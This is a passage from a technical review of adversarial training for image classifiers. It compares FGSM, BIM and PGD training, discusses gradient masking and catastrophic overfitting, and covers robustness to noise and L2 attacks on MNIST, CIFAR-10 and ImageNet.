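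Label leaking inflates accuracy under FGSM, but it can't fully explain why single-step training fails against multi-step attacks. Under BIM at ε = 8, the network trained on the least-likely-class step scored 23.5%, compared with 26.4% for an undefended network. Training on the least-likely-class step did help considerably against other one-step attacks. In a separate comparison at ε = 8, it raised accuracy under ordinary FGSM from 37.9% to 76.2%, while training on FGSM computed from the network's own predicted label reached only 40.9%.

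### Curved loss near the images

FGSM training lowers the loss at one point, where the FGSM step lands. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that a flexible network can do this in two ways. It can become robust, so that no point in the L∞ box around the image has a high loss, or it can change its loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image no longer leads to the high-loss points. Both give a training loss near zero, so nothing in the training objective favors the first.

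Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is 0.1 at the clean image, rises to 3 a quarter of the way to the edge of the box, and falls back to 0.1 at the edge. FGSM moves straight to the edge, where the loss is 0.1, so training on that example barely changes the weights. BIM with steps of ε/8 reaches the peak on its second step.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this kind of bending in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on the least-likely-class step. They measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a single-step and a multi-step attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.13 on an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network also had longer gradients (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss surface had not simply gone flat.

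They then attacked both networks at ε = 16/256. These are error rates, so higher means a more successful attack:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Single-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

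The single-step-trained network resists the one-step attack almost completely, but examples built on a different network fool it more often than examples built on its own gradients, which is a familiar sign of gradient masking. Single-step training can therefore leave a network vulnerable to attacks that don't depend on its gradients. The transferred attack is also fairly weak, since it was built to fool a different network. A decision-based attack run directly on the trained network would be a more rigorous test.

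In the last and most damaging row, a small random step followed by one gradient step did more harm than two gradient steps, so the first gradient, taken at the clean image, was less useful to the attacker than a random direction. The gradient became informative again a short distance away. This kind of masking mainly hides errors from attacks that compute a single gradient at the clean image. L2 BIM recomputes its gradient at every step, so it should often get past the masking, although a one-step L2 attack might not.

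Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the attacked images from other networks whose weights are already fixed. The network in training therefore can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own loss. For Inception v3, the worst error rate across 20 attacks transferred from unseen networks fell from 40.8% with ordinary single-step training to 33.4% with the ensemble method. The researchers later added that newer transferred attacks push the error rate to at least 78% on every model they had tested. Iterative attacks on the network's own gradients remained about as successful as before, so the method reduced the masking without producing a network that withstands BIM or PGD.

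### Catastrophic overfitting

When FGSM training fails, it usually does so suddenly, partway through a run that had been going well. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, called this catastrophic overfitting.

Early in training, the loss is close to linear within the L∞ ball, so FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations. Training against one attack also lowers the loss under the other, and accuracy rises under both.

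Then the loss begins to bend along the FGSM direction. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, tracked this on CIFAR-10 by measuring how much the gradient changes between the clean image and the end of the FGSM step:

R = ‖∇L(x + ε · sign(g)) − ∇L(x)‖₂

Here g is the gradient at the clean image, ∇L(x). If the loss were exactly linear, R would be zero. In the FGSM training run, R stayed small for a while and then rose sharply.

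Accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses at the same time. Wong and colleagues saw it drop to 0% even on the training images. Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, stays high, so a developer who monitors only that won't notice the collapse.

Training then does little to help the network recover, because FGSM no longer finds the high-loss points that would correct it. De Jorge and colleagues found that when networks collapsed, their gradient norms grew by several orders of magnitude. The FGSM perturbations, which had shown recognisable structure early in training, became hard to interpret.

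In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the FGSM-trained network ended with 9.1% accuracy under a 20-step L∞ attack, compared with 44.4% for a network trained on the multi-step attack. When they added R to the training loss as a penalty, FGSM training reached robust accuracy at least as high as multi-step training on CIFAR-10, in about half the time. Because they changed the curvature and robustness improved, this result is much stronger evidence that curvature causes the collapse than the timing alone, which could be explained by something else causing both.

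The simplest protection is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues checked accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and halted when it collapsed. Stopping there gave a robust accuracy of 38.9%, compared with zero at the end of the full run, but accuracy on clean images was lower, at 71.1% instead of 85.2%.

### Random starts, penalties and noise

Wong and colleagues also found that a random start can prevent the collapse. Their version of FGSM draws a starting perturbation uniformly from the box, takes one signed gradient step of size α, and clips the result back to the box. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44.0% with α = ε, and to 46.1% with α = 1.25ε. With α = 2ε, accuracy was 0%. A step of 2ε moves every pixel to the edge of its range from any starting point, so the network trains only on corners of the box, as it does with plain FGSM.

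Not every kind of random start works. Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on their own attack, in which the random step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down. The network's accuracy was over 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues blame the narrow range of training examples, in which each pixel is either unchanged or moved by the full ε, with nothing in between.

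They also checked that the gain was genuine by applying an exact verification method to two small MNIST networks. The method determines whether any point in the L∞ box causes an error. At ε = 0.1, verified accuracy was 96.8% after random-start FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking can't inflate these figures, because the method doesn't rely on an attack to find errors. It is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence for their robustness still comes from attacks.

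A random start stops working as the budget grows. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) therefore adds a penalty called GradAlign. It compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η away:

penalty = λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)))

The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way and grows as the loss becomes more curved. It prevented catastrophic overfitting at larger budgets and narrowed the gap to ten-step PGD training. But training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM, because the penalty requires differentiating the gradient.

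De Jorge and colleagues got a similar result more cheaply with stronger noise. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise η of up to 2ε per pixel, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image, and doesn't clip the result back to the box:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇L(x + η))

The table gives these methods' CIFAR-10 results, all under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. De Jorge and colleagues don't restate the budget beside their N-FGSM figure, but the surrounding tests use 8/255, like the rest of the table.

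| Training attack | Source | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | Wong and colleagues | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start, α = ε | Wong and colleagues | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM, random start, α = 1.25ε | Wong and colleagues | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM, random start, α = 2ε | Wong and colleagues | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | de Jorge and colleagues | 81.9% | 48.1% |
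| N-FGSM | de Jorge and colleagues | 80.6% | 48.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Wong and colleagues | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues' claim that random-start FGSM training is as effective as PGD training holds against the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD. But when Wong and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD using their own faster recipe, it did 4.6 points better than their best FGSM result, though it took 69 minutes instead of 12. De Jorge and colleagues also found a gap between single-step methods and ten-step PGD training, which widened as the perturbation budget grew.

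The budget of 8/255 also seems close to the limit for random-start FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues reproduced the 46.1% almost exactly, but in the same paper they also list 8/255 as a budget at which the method fails. They cite other work in which longer training made collapse more likely, which may explain the discrepancy. To judge whether a network trained with random-start FGSM is robust, a reader also needs to know the step size, the budget, the length of training and how the finished network performed in a multi-step test.

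Researchers still disagree about why noise helps. According to de Jorge and colleagues, the GradAlign paper argued that the random start works mainly by shortening the perturbation, which keeps it where the loss is nearly linear. The results of Wong and colleagues fit this explanation. By a simple calculation, a random start with α = 1.25ε gives perturbations about 11% shorter in L2 length than FGSM's, and the two settings that collapsed both use the full length. But N-FGSM doesn't collapse even though its perturbations are about 50% longer than FGSM's, so shorter perturbations can't be the main reason noise helps.

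Wider coverage of the box is a better explanation, but it doesn't account for everything either. With noise of size ε, de Jorge and colleagues obtained 49.7% robust accuracy with a step of 1.25ε and 0% with a step of 1.5ε, although the larger step only modestly changes which perturbations the network sees. Without noise, robust accuracy was zero even with large steps.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) connects the random start to GradAlign by treating local linearity as a form of insensitivity to random noise. It compares noise with CutMix, Cutout and Mixup, three other common ways of varying training images, which blank out parts of them or combine several. Only noise made the loss more linear.

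This complicates the question of whether FGSM training protects against additive noise. An N-FGSM network has trained on images with uniform noise of up to twice the attack budget. If it does well in a noise test, the noise in its training may be part of the reason, even though de Jorge and colleagues found that noise alone gave no significant robustness to larger attacks. Random-start FGSM has a milder version of the same problem. Plain FGSM would be a cleaner test of transfer, but it is the version most likely to have collapsed.

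Researchers were still studying single-step training in 2026. *SORA* (2026), on second-order attacks for fast adversarial training, describes random-start FGSM at ε = 8/255 and GradAlign among its comparison methods. The basic form of the collapse is now well known, so a current study that trains on plain FGSM at this ε without checking for it would be hard to take seriously.

### BIM and PGD as training attacks

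BIM and PGD differ only in the starting point, so comparing them would test whether a random start matters as much for multi-step training as it does for FGSM. None of the studies in this section trains the same network both ways with everything else held fixed, so the evidence here is indirect. Direct comparisons may exist elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues call their training attack PGD but define it as starting from the clean image, so their 44.4% is a result for BIM training. It falls between the 43.7% and 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues obtained with a random start at the same budget. The networks and training recipes differ, and Huang and colleagues also started their test attack from the clean image, which could favour a network trained that way. Still, BIM training clearly didn't collapse as FGSM training did. Wong and colleagues treat the choice of starting point as minor, since their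 outline of PGD training starts the perturbation at zero and adds "or randomly initialized" as an alternative.

In an earlier attempt, Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterative examples on ImageNet, but this added no robustness and lowered accuracy on clean images. They suspected that their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks can fail under multi-step training, with some predicting the same class for every image. Tramèr and colleagues noted in 2020 that others had since made multi-step training work on ImageNet. The early failure is therefore better evidence about network size and training recipe than about the missing random start.

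The restart experiments of Mądry and colleagues give a reason to expect similar results. PGD's end points had similar losses, so a single start from the clean image, as in BIM, should usually find an attack of about the same strength. But the directions to those points were nearly perpendicular, and the points lay about as far apart as two random points in the box, an L2 distance of about 1.4 on CIFAR-10 at this budget. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, where BIM would be unlikely to go.

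Without random starts, a network could in theory learn to resist only the points that BIM finds, much as FGSM-trained networks learn to handle only corners of the L∞ ball. This is harder with BIM because each step corrects for the curvature of the loss, so bending the loss near the clean image is no longer enough to keep the attack from finding a peak. The number of steps may matter more than whether the start is random. De Jorge and colleagues found that two-step PGD training also suffers catastrophic overfitting at larger budgets, so taking more than one step doesn't always prevent it. With seven or more steps at 8/255, these studies show no sign that BIM and PGD training produce very different L∞ robustness. It is less certain that they produce the same robustness to noise, since only PGD training begins from noisy images.

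## Tests with additive noise

A network that is robust in the L∞ box must also withstand uniform noise of the same size. Most noise tests use stronger noise, so this guarantee doesn't apply and the effect of adversarial training has to be measured. PGD training made a CIFAR-10 network more tolerant of noise and an MNIST network less tolerant, while L∞ training did not improve noise tolerance on ImageNet.

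### PGD training on CIFAR-10

Ford and colleagues used two CIFAR-10 networks released by Mądry and colleagues, one with ordinary training and one with PGD training. They also trained the same kind of network on images with Gaussian noise, drawing a new σ between 0 and 0.4 for each image. On ImageNet they compared only ordinary training and noise training, because nobody had released a robust ImageNet network.

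For each test image, they looked for the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and for the L2 distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. The half-space formula predicts that this distance is 2.33σ. If the network misclassified the image without noise, σ was set to 0. The PGD search stopped at a distance of 1, so any larger distance was recorded as 1.

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian training and PGD training both raised the tolerated noise and the distance on average. Gaussian training raised the tolerated noise more, and PGD training raised the distance more. The two measures therefore move together, but one can't simply replace the other. It is uncertain how much more PGD training raised the distance, since the cap at length 1 would understate the difference and any errors that the search missed would exaggerate it.

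Ford and colleagues also made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image at σ = 0.1, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median distance to an error. For a given error rate in noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets an upper limit on this median, and the networks were close to it. A network near the limit can increase the median much further only by making fewer errors in noise. PGD training on CIFAR-10 increased it mostly in this way.

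PGD's random start may contribute to the protection against additive noise, because it exposes the network to uniform noise during training. However, that noise has a typical L2 length of only 1.0 on CIFAR-10, while Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5. The random start would therefore have to protect against noise more than five times as long as the noise it typically adds.

Ford and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that distorts the test images in many ways at five strengths. The table shows accuracy on three of its noise types, averaged over the five strengths. Speckle and shot noise are stronger in brighter pixels, and impulse noise replaces random pixels with extreme values, so none is exactly additive noise with a fixed σ.

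| Training | Speckle | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| PGD | 81.8% | 82.8% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.1% | 91.8% | 81.5% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

PGD training achieved 67% of the gain on speckle noise that came from training on noise up to 0.1, 72% of the gain on shot noise and 55% on impulse noise. The PGD-trained network did this despite starting almost eight points behind on clean images. This is good evidence that robustness to PGD transfers to noise.

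The benefit doesn't extend to all distortions. On images with reduced contrast, the ordinary network scored 92.2% and the PGD-trained one 77.0%. Fog also hurt the PGD-trained network more than the ordinary one. Training on noise had the same side effect, and the network trained on noise up to 0.4 scored only 41.5% with reduced contrast.

Even networks trained directly on noise make many errors. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at the same σ, test accuracy was 94.8% at σ = 0.025, 90.4% at 0.075 and 77.5% at 0.15. Before clipping, these noise levels have typical L2 lengths of about 1.4, 4.2 and 8.3. At σ = 0.15 the network classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, so it fit the training set but generalized much less well to new images. A PGD-trained network with 75% accuracy at σ = 0.15 would do about as well as one trained on that noise.

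### The MNIST exception

On MNIST, Ford and colleagues found the opposite. They compared the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues with an ordinarily trained one:

| Test images | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, p = 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise in 100 main directions, σ = 0.3 | 63.3% | 47.1% |
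| Random shifts of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

PGD training raised the error rate under Gaussian noise from 3.1% to 21.8%. Pepper noise, which usually means turning randomly chosen pixels black, did even more damage. The PGD-trained network was better only when the distortion moved pixels instead of changing their values.

The fourth row uses Gaussian noise restricted to the 100 directions in which MNIST images vary most. Its typical length is 3.0, compared with 8.4 for the unrestricted noise before clipping, but it reduced both networks' accuracy much more. Noise spread over all 784 directions mostly falls in directions that don't affect the label, so a test result for "noise of length 3" means little without the noise's distribution.

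Ford and colleagues explain the exception by the thresholding described earlier, in which the network rounds each pixel to black or white.

With a threshold of 0.5, a black background pixel (value 0) stays black when Gaussian noise adds 0.4, as it would under any L∞ change of up to 0.3. If the noise adds 0.6, the threshold enlarges the disturbance by outputting 1, so the later layers receive a fully white pixel instead of the grey one an ordinary network would receive.

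At σ = 0.3 these effects roughly cancel out over a whole image. Before the threshold, the clipped noise is spread faintly over half the image and has a length of about 5.9. Afterwards about 37 pixels have flipped completely, a perturbation of length 6.1. But at σ = 0.15 the same calculation gives an average of only 0.3 flipped pixels per image, so most draws flip none. A thresholding network should therefore cope very well with Gaussian noise up to some level and then get worse quickly. Ford and colleagues report results only for σ = 0.3, and the PGD-trained network might not look inferior at half that level.

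Thresholding is at most part of the explanation, because it doesn't account for the pepper noise result. A fully black pixel passes through the threshold unchanged, so the later layers of the PGD-trained network receive the same image as the ordinary network, yet they perform far worse on it. Some part of the network after the threshold must also be more fragile, but Ford and colleagues don't identify it.

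A second set of tests shows the same pattern. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested the PGD-trained network on MNIST-C, a benchmark of distorted digits, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Its accuracy was 98% under shot noise, the same as that of an ordinary network of the same design. Under impulse noise its accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the ordinary network. A network trained with a certified defence, whose guarantee doesn't depend on attacks, was also less accurate under impulse noise than its ordinary counterpart (65% compared with 91%).

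Rusak and colleagues also tested a network trained on DDN, an iterative gradient attack that searches for small L2 perturbations. It scored 97% under impulse noise, one point above the normally trained network, so adversarial training on MNIST doesn't always harm noise robustness. Thresholding is an easy defense against L∞ attacks on nearly black-and-white images, but an L2 attack can concentrate its whole perturbation on a few pixels and push them across the threshold. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate values, so a network can't round them to two levels without losing much of the picture. The harm is therefore probably specific to datasets like MNIST.

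### Heavier noise on ImageNet

The encouraging CIFAR-10 result did not repeat on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues tested two published L∞-trained networks on ImageNet-C, the equivalent benchmark for ImageNet, and compared each with an ordinary network of similar design. In Gaussian noise, the L∞-trained ResNet-50 was less accurate than the ordinary one (20.5% compared with 29.3%), while the L∞-trained ResNet-152 was about as accurate (35.2% compared with 35.7%). In impulse noise, both L∞-trained networks were less accurate, at 12.4% compared with 23.8% for ResNet-50 and 24.8% compared with 29.6% for ResNet-152.

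The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 60.5% on clean images, about 15 points below the ordinary one. It also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy in Gaussian noise, 34% compared with 39% for the ordinary network, so its lower clean accuracy explains only part of its lower accuracy in noise.

File compression is another possible cause. ImageNet-C comes as JPEG files, and Ford and colleagues found that compression can hide the benefit of noise training. Their noise-trained ImageNet network scored 67.5% when they added Gaussian noise directly and 40.3% on the published files. Compression seems unlikely to explain the adversarially trained ResNet-50's result, because that network handled the benchmark's separate JPEG distortion slightly better than the ordinary network did.

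The amount of noise may matter more. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a σ between 0.08 and 0.38. Even at the lowest level, a typical pixel value moves by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the whole perturbation has an L2 norm of about 31 before clipping. Ford and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 measure is based on the point where noise just begins to cause errors, and a network could improve there without improving under noise strong enough to make most networks fail. The studies also use different networks and training recipes, so the size of the noise is only one possible explanation, and none of these experiments isolates its effect.

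### FGSM and BIM training

For FGSM training, *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to the question. The researchers trained LeNet-5 and AlexNet-8 networks on 24 versions of MNIST. Each version contained the 60,000 clean images and 20,000 FGSM examples with perturbations of a single L2 length, from 0.5 to 12 in steps of 0.5. They then tested each network on Gaussian noise and on FGSM examples at the same 24 L2 lengths, and averaged the results.

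FGSM training had little effect on accuracy under additive noise. The LeNet-5 networks stayed at around 90% until the training perturbations reached length 9, where training became unstable. The AlexNet-8 networks improved slightly with training perturbations shorter than 3.5 and gradually got worse with longer ones, though they stayed above 80%. Accuracy under FGSM rose above 80% only with training perturbations of at least length 4, where the accuracy of AlexNet-8 under noise was already falling. Training on Gaussian noise raised AlexNet-8's accuracy under noise from below 90% to nearly 100%.

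This is a small amount of transfer at best, and the study can't show whether the networks were even robust in the L∞ box, because Wang and colleagues tested no multi-step attack. They also seem to have generated the FGSM test images once and reused them for every network, so accuracy may be high partly because the images were made to fool a different network. The noise results don't have this problem.

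The longest perturbations also exceed any reasonable budget. On MNIST, an FGSM perturbation of length 8 has an L∞ size of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, depending on how much of it clipping removes. At length 12, the size is up to about 0.6. An attacker can turn any image grey once the size is above 0.5. The decline at large training perturbations may occur because the training images no longer show a recognisable digit.

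None of the studies in this section measures the noise robustness of a BIM-trained network, although such measurements may exist elsewhere. BIM and PGD training seem to produce similar L∞ robustness at 8/255, so a reasonable guess is that they also produce similar noise robustness on CIFAR-10. A direct comparison would test this guess and show how much PGD's random start contributes to noise robustness, because BIM training includes no random noise.

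### Training on noise to stop attacks

If adversarial training can protect against noise, training on noise might also protect against attacks, and it would take far less computation because it needs no attack during training. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though on CIFAR-10 it was smaller than the improvement from PGD training. Wang and colleagues found almost no improvement on MNIST, where no network trained on Gaussian noise scored above 40% on their FGSM images. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly found that networks trained on noise had nearly the same error rate under FGSM as an undefended network.

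Rusak and colleagues measured robustness to both noise and adversarial attacks on the same ImageNet networks. They fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on batches in which half of the images had Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. In a stronger version, a small second network learned to produce the noise distribution that most confused the classifier. The noise was still drawn independently at each position, so it could not target particular parts of an image. To measure noise tolerance, they drew a random noise vector for each image and scaled it up until the classifier made a mistake.

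| Training | Median L2 length of Gaussian noise tolerated | Accuracy under L2 attack, ε = 0.12 | Accuracy under L∞ attack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | not reported | 58.1% | 58.5% |

The tolerated L2 lengths were practically identical for uniform and Gaussian noise, so the choice between these two distributions hardly matters for independent noise of a given length.

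Noise training improved accuracy by about 10 points against extremely small perturbations. Their L∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The adversarially trained network lost only two points to that attack, from a clean accuracy of 60.5%.

The table also allows a rough comparison between noise tolerance and L2 distance. The ordinary network's accuracy is below 50% at an L2 budget of 0.12, so its median distance to an error is less than 0.12. Random noise must therefore have an L2 norm more than 300 times that of an attack to cause an error. This fits the √d rule of Fawzi and colleagues, which gives a factor of about 388 for an image of this size.

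The network trained on learned noise has a median distance of about 0.12 under the L2 attack, but it tolerates noise of length 136.7, which is more than 1,100 times larger. Training increased its noise tolerance by a factor of 3.5, but most of that gain did not carry over to the L2 attack unless the ordinary network's median distance is far below 0.12. Noise training can make a network more robust in typical directions while a small perturbation in a rare direction still causes an error.

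On MNIST, Gaussian training gave larger gains. It raised accuracy from 73.2% to 89.2% under an L2 attack of length 1.5, and from 55.8% to 73.6% under an L∞ attack of size 0.1.

Rusak and colleagues used DDN for the L2 tests and PGD for the L∞ tests, both with access to the network's gradients. On ImageNet, doubling the number of steps from 100 to 200 made no significant difference, so the attacks weren't too short. This result doesn't rule out masked gradients, which would hinder a longer attack too. The researchers ran no decision-based attack and presented the figures only as a check that noise training had not reduced adversarial robustness.

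*ZK-GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) trains a classifier without adversarial examples, using clean images and images with Gaussian noise. A second network, the discriminator, receives only the classifier's raw output scores and is trained to predict whether the input contained noise. The classifier is trained both to label images correctly and to prevent the discriminator from detecting the noise. In theory, this pushes the classifier towards features that noise doesn't disturb.

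On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the training noise has σ = 0.5, and the test attacks have L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Training | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, BIM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| ZK-GanDef | 99.0% | 98.7% | 60.9% | 46.3% | 54.9% |
| FGSM | 98.8% | 9.7% | 41.5% | 30.7% | 33.9% |
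| PGD | 97.6% | 95.6% | 56.2% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

ZK-GanDef, which was trained without attack examples, has higher accuracy under PGD than the PGD-trained classifier on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10, BIM lowers accuracy more than PGD does with the same budget. Both attacks search the same box of perturbations, so any error BIM finds also counts against robustness to PGD. The true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore at most 46.3% for ZK-GanDef and 49.2% for the PGD-trained classifier. ZK-GanDef's apparent lead under PGD comes from a PGD attack that missed errors.

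On MNIST, the attacks barely affected ZK-GanDef, and its accuracy under FGSM was slightly higher than its accuracy on clean images. Liu and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to turn digits into pure black and white. If so, this thresholding could make it truly robust to L∞ perturbations, as it seems to do for the PGD-trained MNIST network. But thresholding also removes the gradient, which would stop all three attacks whether or not the classifier was robust. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

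Liu and colleagues used only FGSM, BIM and PGD from a standard library. They did not try a decision-based attack or an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence. An adaptive attacker could, for example, replace the defence's threshold with a smooth curve when computing gradients. Their comparison also included two older noise-training methods that penalise large output scores, or differences between them. These methods reached about 60% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, but only 16.1% and 14.2% on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing at the same size. On CIFAR-10 they failed to train. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a noise-based defence works on photographs.

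### Noise as a check on a claimed defence

A noise test takes little compute, needs no gradients and is hard to get wrong, so it is a useful check on a defence. Ford and colleagues tried it on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. Most process the image before classification, for example by compressing it, reducing its colour depth, smoothing it, or resizing and padding it at random. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Their apparent success came from gradient masking, which left the errors in place.

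Suppose someone tests a defence with L2 BIM and claims that most images are safe from any L2 perturbation of length 0.5. If the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05, the half-space formula gives a distance of about 0.12 to the nearest error. The formula is only approximate, but a fourfold discrepancy is a good reason to try a decision-based attack before believing the claim.

A good noise result is much weaker evidence of adversarial robustness. In one ImageNet example from Ford and colleagues, the network misclassified only 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08, where the noise has a length of about 31. The half-space formula predicted an error at distance 0.25. PGD found one at 0.19 when it targeted a particular wrong class, and at 0.024, less than a thousandth of the noise's length, when any wrong class counted.

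The gap also appears outside classification. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked neural networks that predict activity in the human visual system. Perturbations with an L2 norm of 5, which people could not see, drastically changed the predictions. Shuffling the values within a perturbation, which preserves its L2 norm, almost eliminated the effect. These networks would have looked stable in any test that used random noise of that size.

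Passing a noise test is especially weak evidence of robustness to attacks if the network was trained on noise. Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet networks, which were trained this way, tolerated much larger noise than an ordinary network but remained easy to attack. Passing is also weak evidence, though less so, for networks trained with FGSM and a strong random start.

Failing a noise test refutes a claim of L∞ robustness only if the noise stays inside the L∞ box. At σ = 0.3, about a third of the Gaussian values exceed 0.3 in magnitude before clipping. The PGD-trained MNIST network can therefore score 78.2% in this noise and still have a robust accuracy of 89.3% in the box, the lowest figure that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD. The noise result does not prove gradient masking, and this network is one of the few defences that had survived outside scrutiny.

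## Tests with L2 iterative attacks

PGD training improved tolerance of additive noise on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, and the same was broadly true of robustness to L2 attacks. The failure on MNIST is easy to miss because the PGD-trained network looks far more robust than it is when tested with L2 BIM.

### Two results for one MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues also tested their PGD-trained networks under the L2 norm, which they had not used in training. They ran PGD with increasing L2 limits and singled out the MNIST network, which kept "quite good accuracy" even at a limit of 4.5, enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. They showed images perturbed this much and thought that these could confuse even a person.

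Schott and colleagues tested the same trained network and came to the opposite conclusion. The smallest L2 perturbations they found had a median length of 1.4, compared with 1.1 for an undefended network. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy was 35% at a budget of 1.5, so it can't be higher than that at 4.5.

The two groups used different attacks. Schott and colleagues ran a large set of them on every network and kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. The set included gradient attacks such as L2 BIM and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. They repeated the gradient attacks with estimated gradients, which they got by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the effect on the network's output. They also tried examples transferred from other networks, Gaussian noise and two decision-based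 attacks:

- The Boundary Attack starts from an image the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the clean image while keeping it misclassified.
- The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the network errs, then restores as many pixels as it can without correcting the error.

The table gives the median perturbation length, with robust accuracy at length 1.5 in brackets. A failed attack counts as infinite length.

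| L2 attack | Undefended network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 (96%) | 5.4 (96%) |
| Transferred examples | 1.1 (14%) | 3.7 (94%) |
| One-step L2 attack | 1.4 (48%) | infinite (96%) |
| DeepFool | 1.2 (18%) | 9.0 (91%) |
| L2 BIM | 1.1 (13%) | 4.8 (88%) |
| L2 BIM, estimated gradients | 1.1 (37%) | 3.4 (88%) |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 (91%) | 1.9 (71%) |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 (21%) | 1.4 (37%) |
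| Best of all attacks | 1.1 (8%) | 1.4 (35%) |

On the undefended network, L2 BIM does nearly as well as all the attacks together. On the PGD-trained network, 88% of images are still correctly classified under L2 BIM at perturbation length 1.5, compared with 35% under the full set of attacks. L2 BIM therefore missed errors within that distance on about 53% of the test images. Schott and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this failure. They read a median perturbation length of more than 5 from the L2 curve that Mądry and colleagues published, and the Boundary Attack reduced the median to 1.4.

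The Gaussian noise results cast doubt on the more than fourfold gain in L2 robustness from PGD training measured with L2 BIM. An attack that follows the gradient should need a much shorter perturbation than random noise does, and on the undefended network the noise is almost five times as long. On the PGD-trained network, L2 BIM's median of 4.8 is only slightly below the noise median of 5.4, and DeepFool's is far above it. L2 BIM is therefore probably following gradients that carry little information.

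Two of the other checks would not have revealed the problem. Transferred examples don't use the tested network's gradients, but the network still classified 94% of images correctly at a perturbation length of 1.5. Using estimated gradients shortened the median perturbation to 3.4 but did not lower the accuracy at length 1.5.

The Gaussian noise medians are 5.2 and 5.4, so PGD training made almost no difference to how much noise the MNIST network tolerates. Ford and colleagues didn't find a benefit either, and at σ = 0.3 they found the PGD-trained network clearly worse than an ordinary one. The two comparisons use different ordinary networks and probably different test designs, since Ford and colleagues used a fixed noise level and Foolbox's older noise attack doesn't.

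### How much L∞ robustness carried over

PGD training improved robustness in L∞, as intended. Against all of Schott and colleagues' L∞ attacks, the median perturbation grew from 0.08 to 0.34, a factor of about four. The L2 median grew by only about a quarter.

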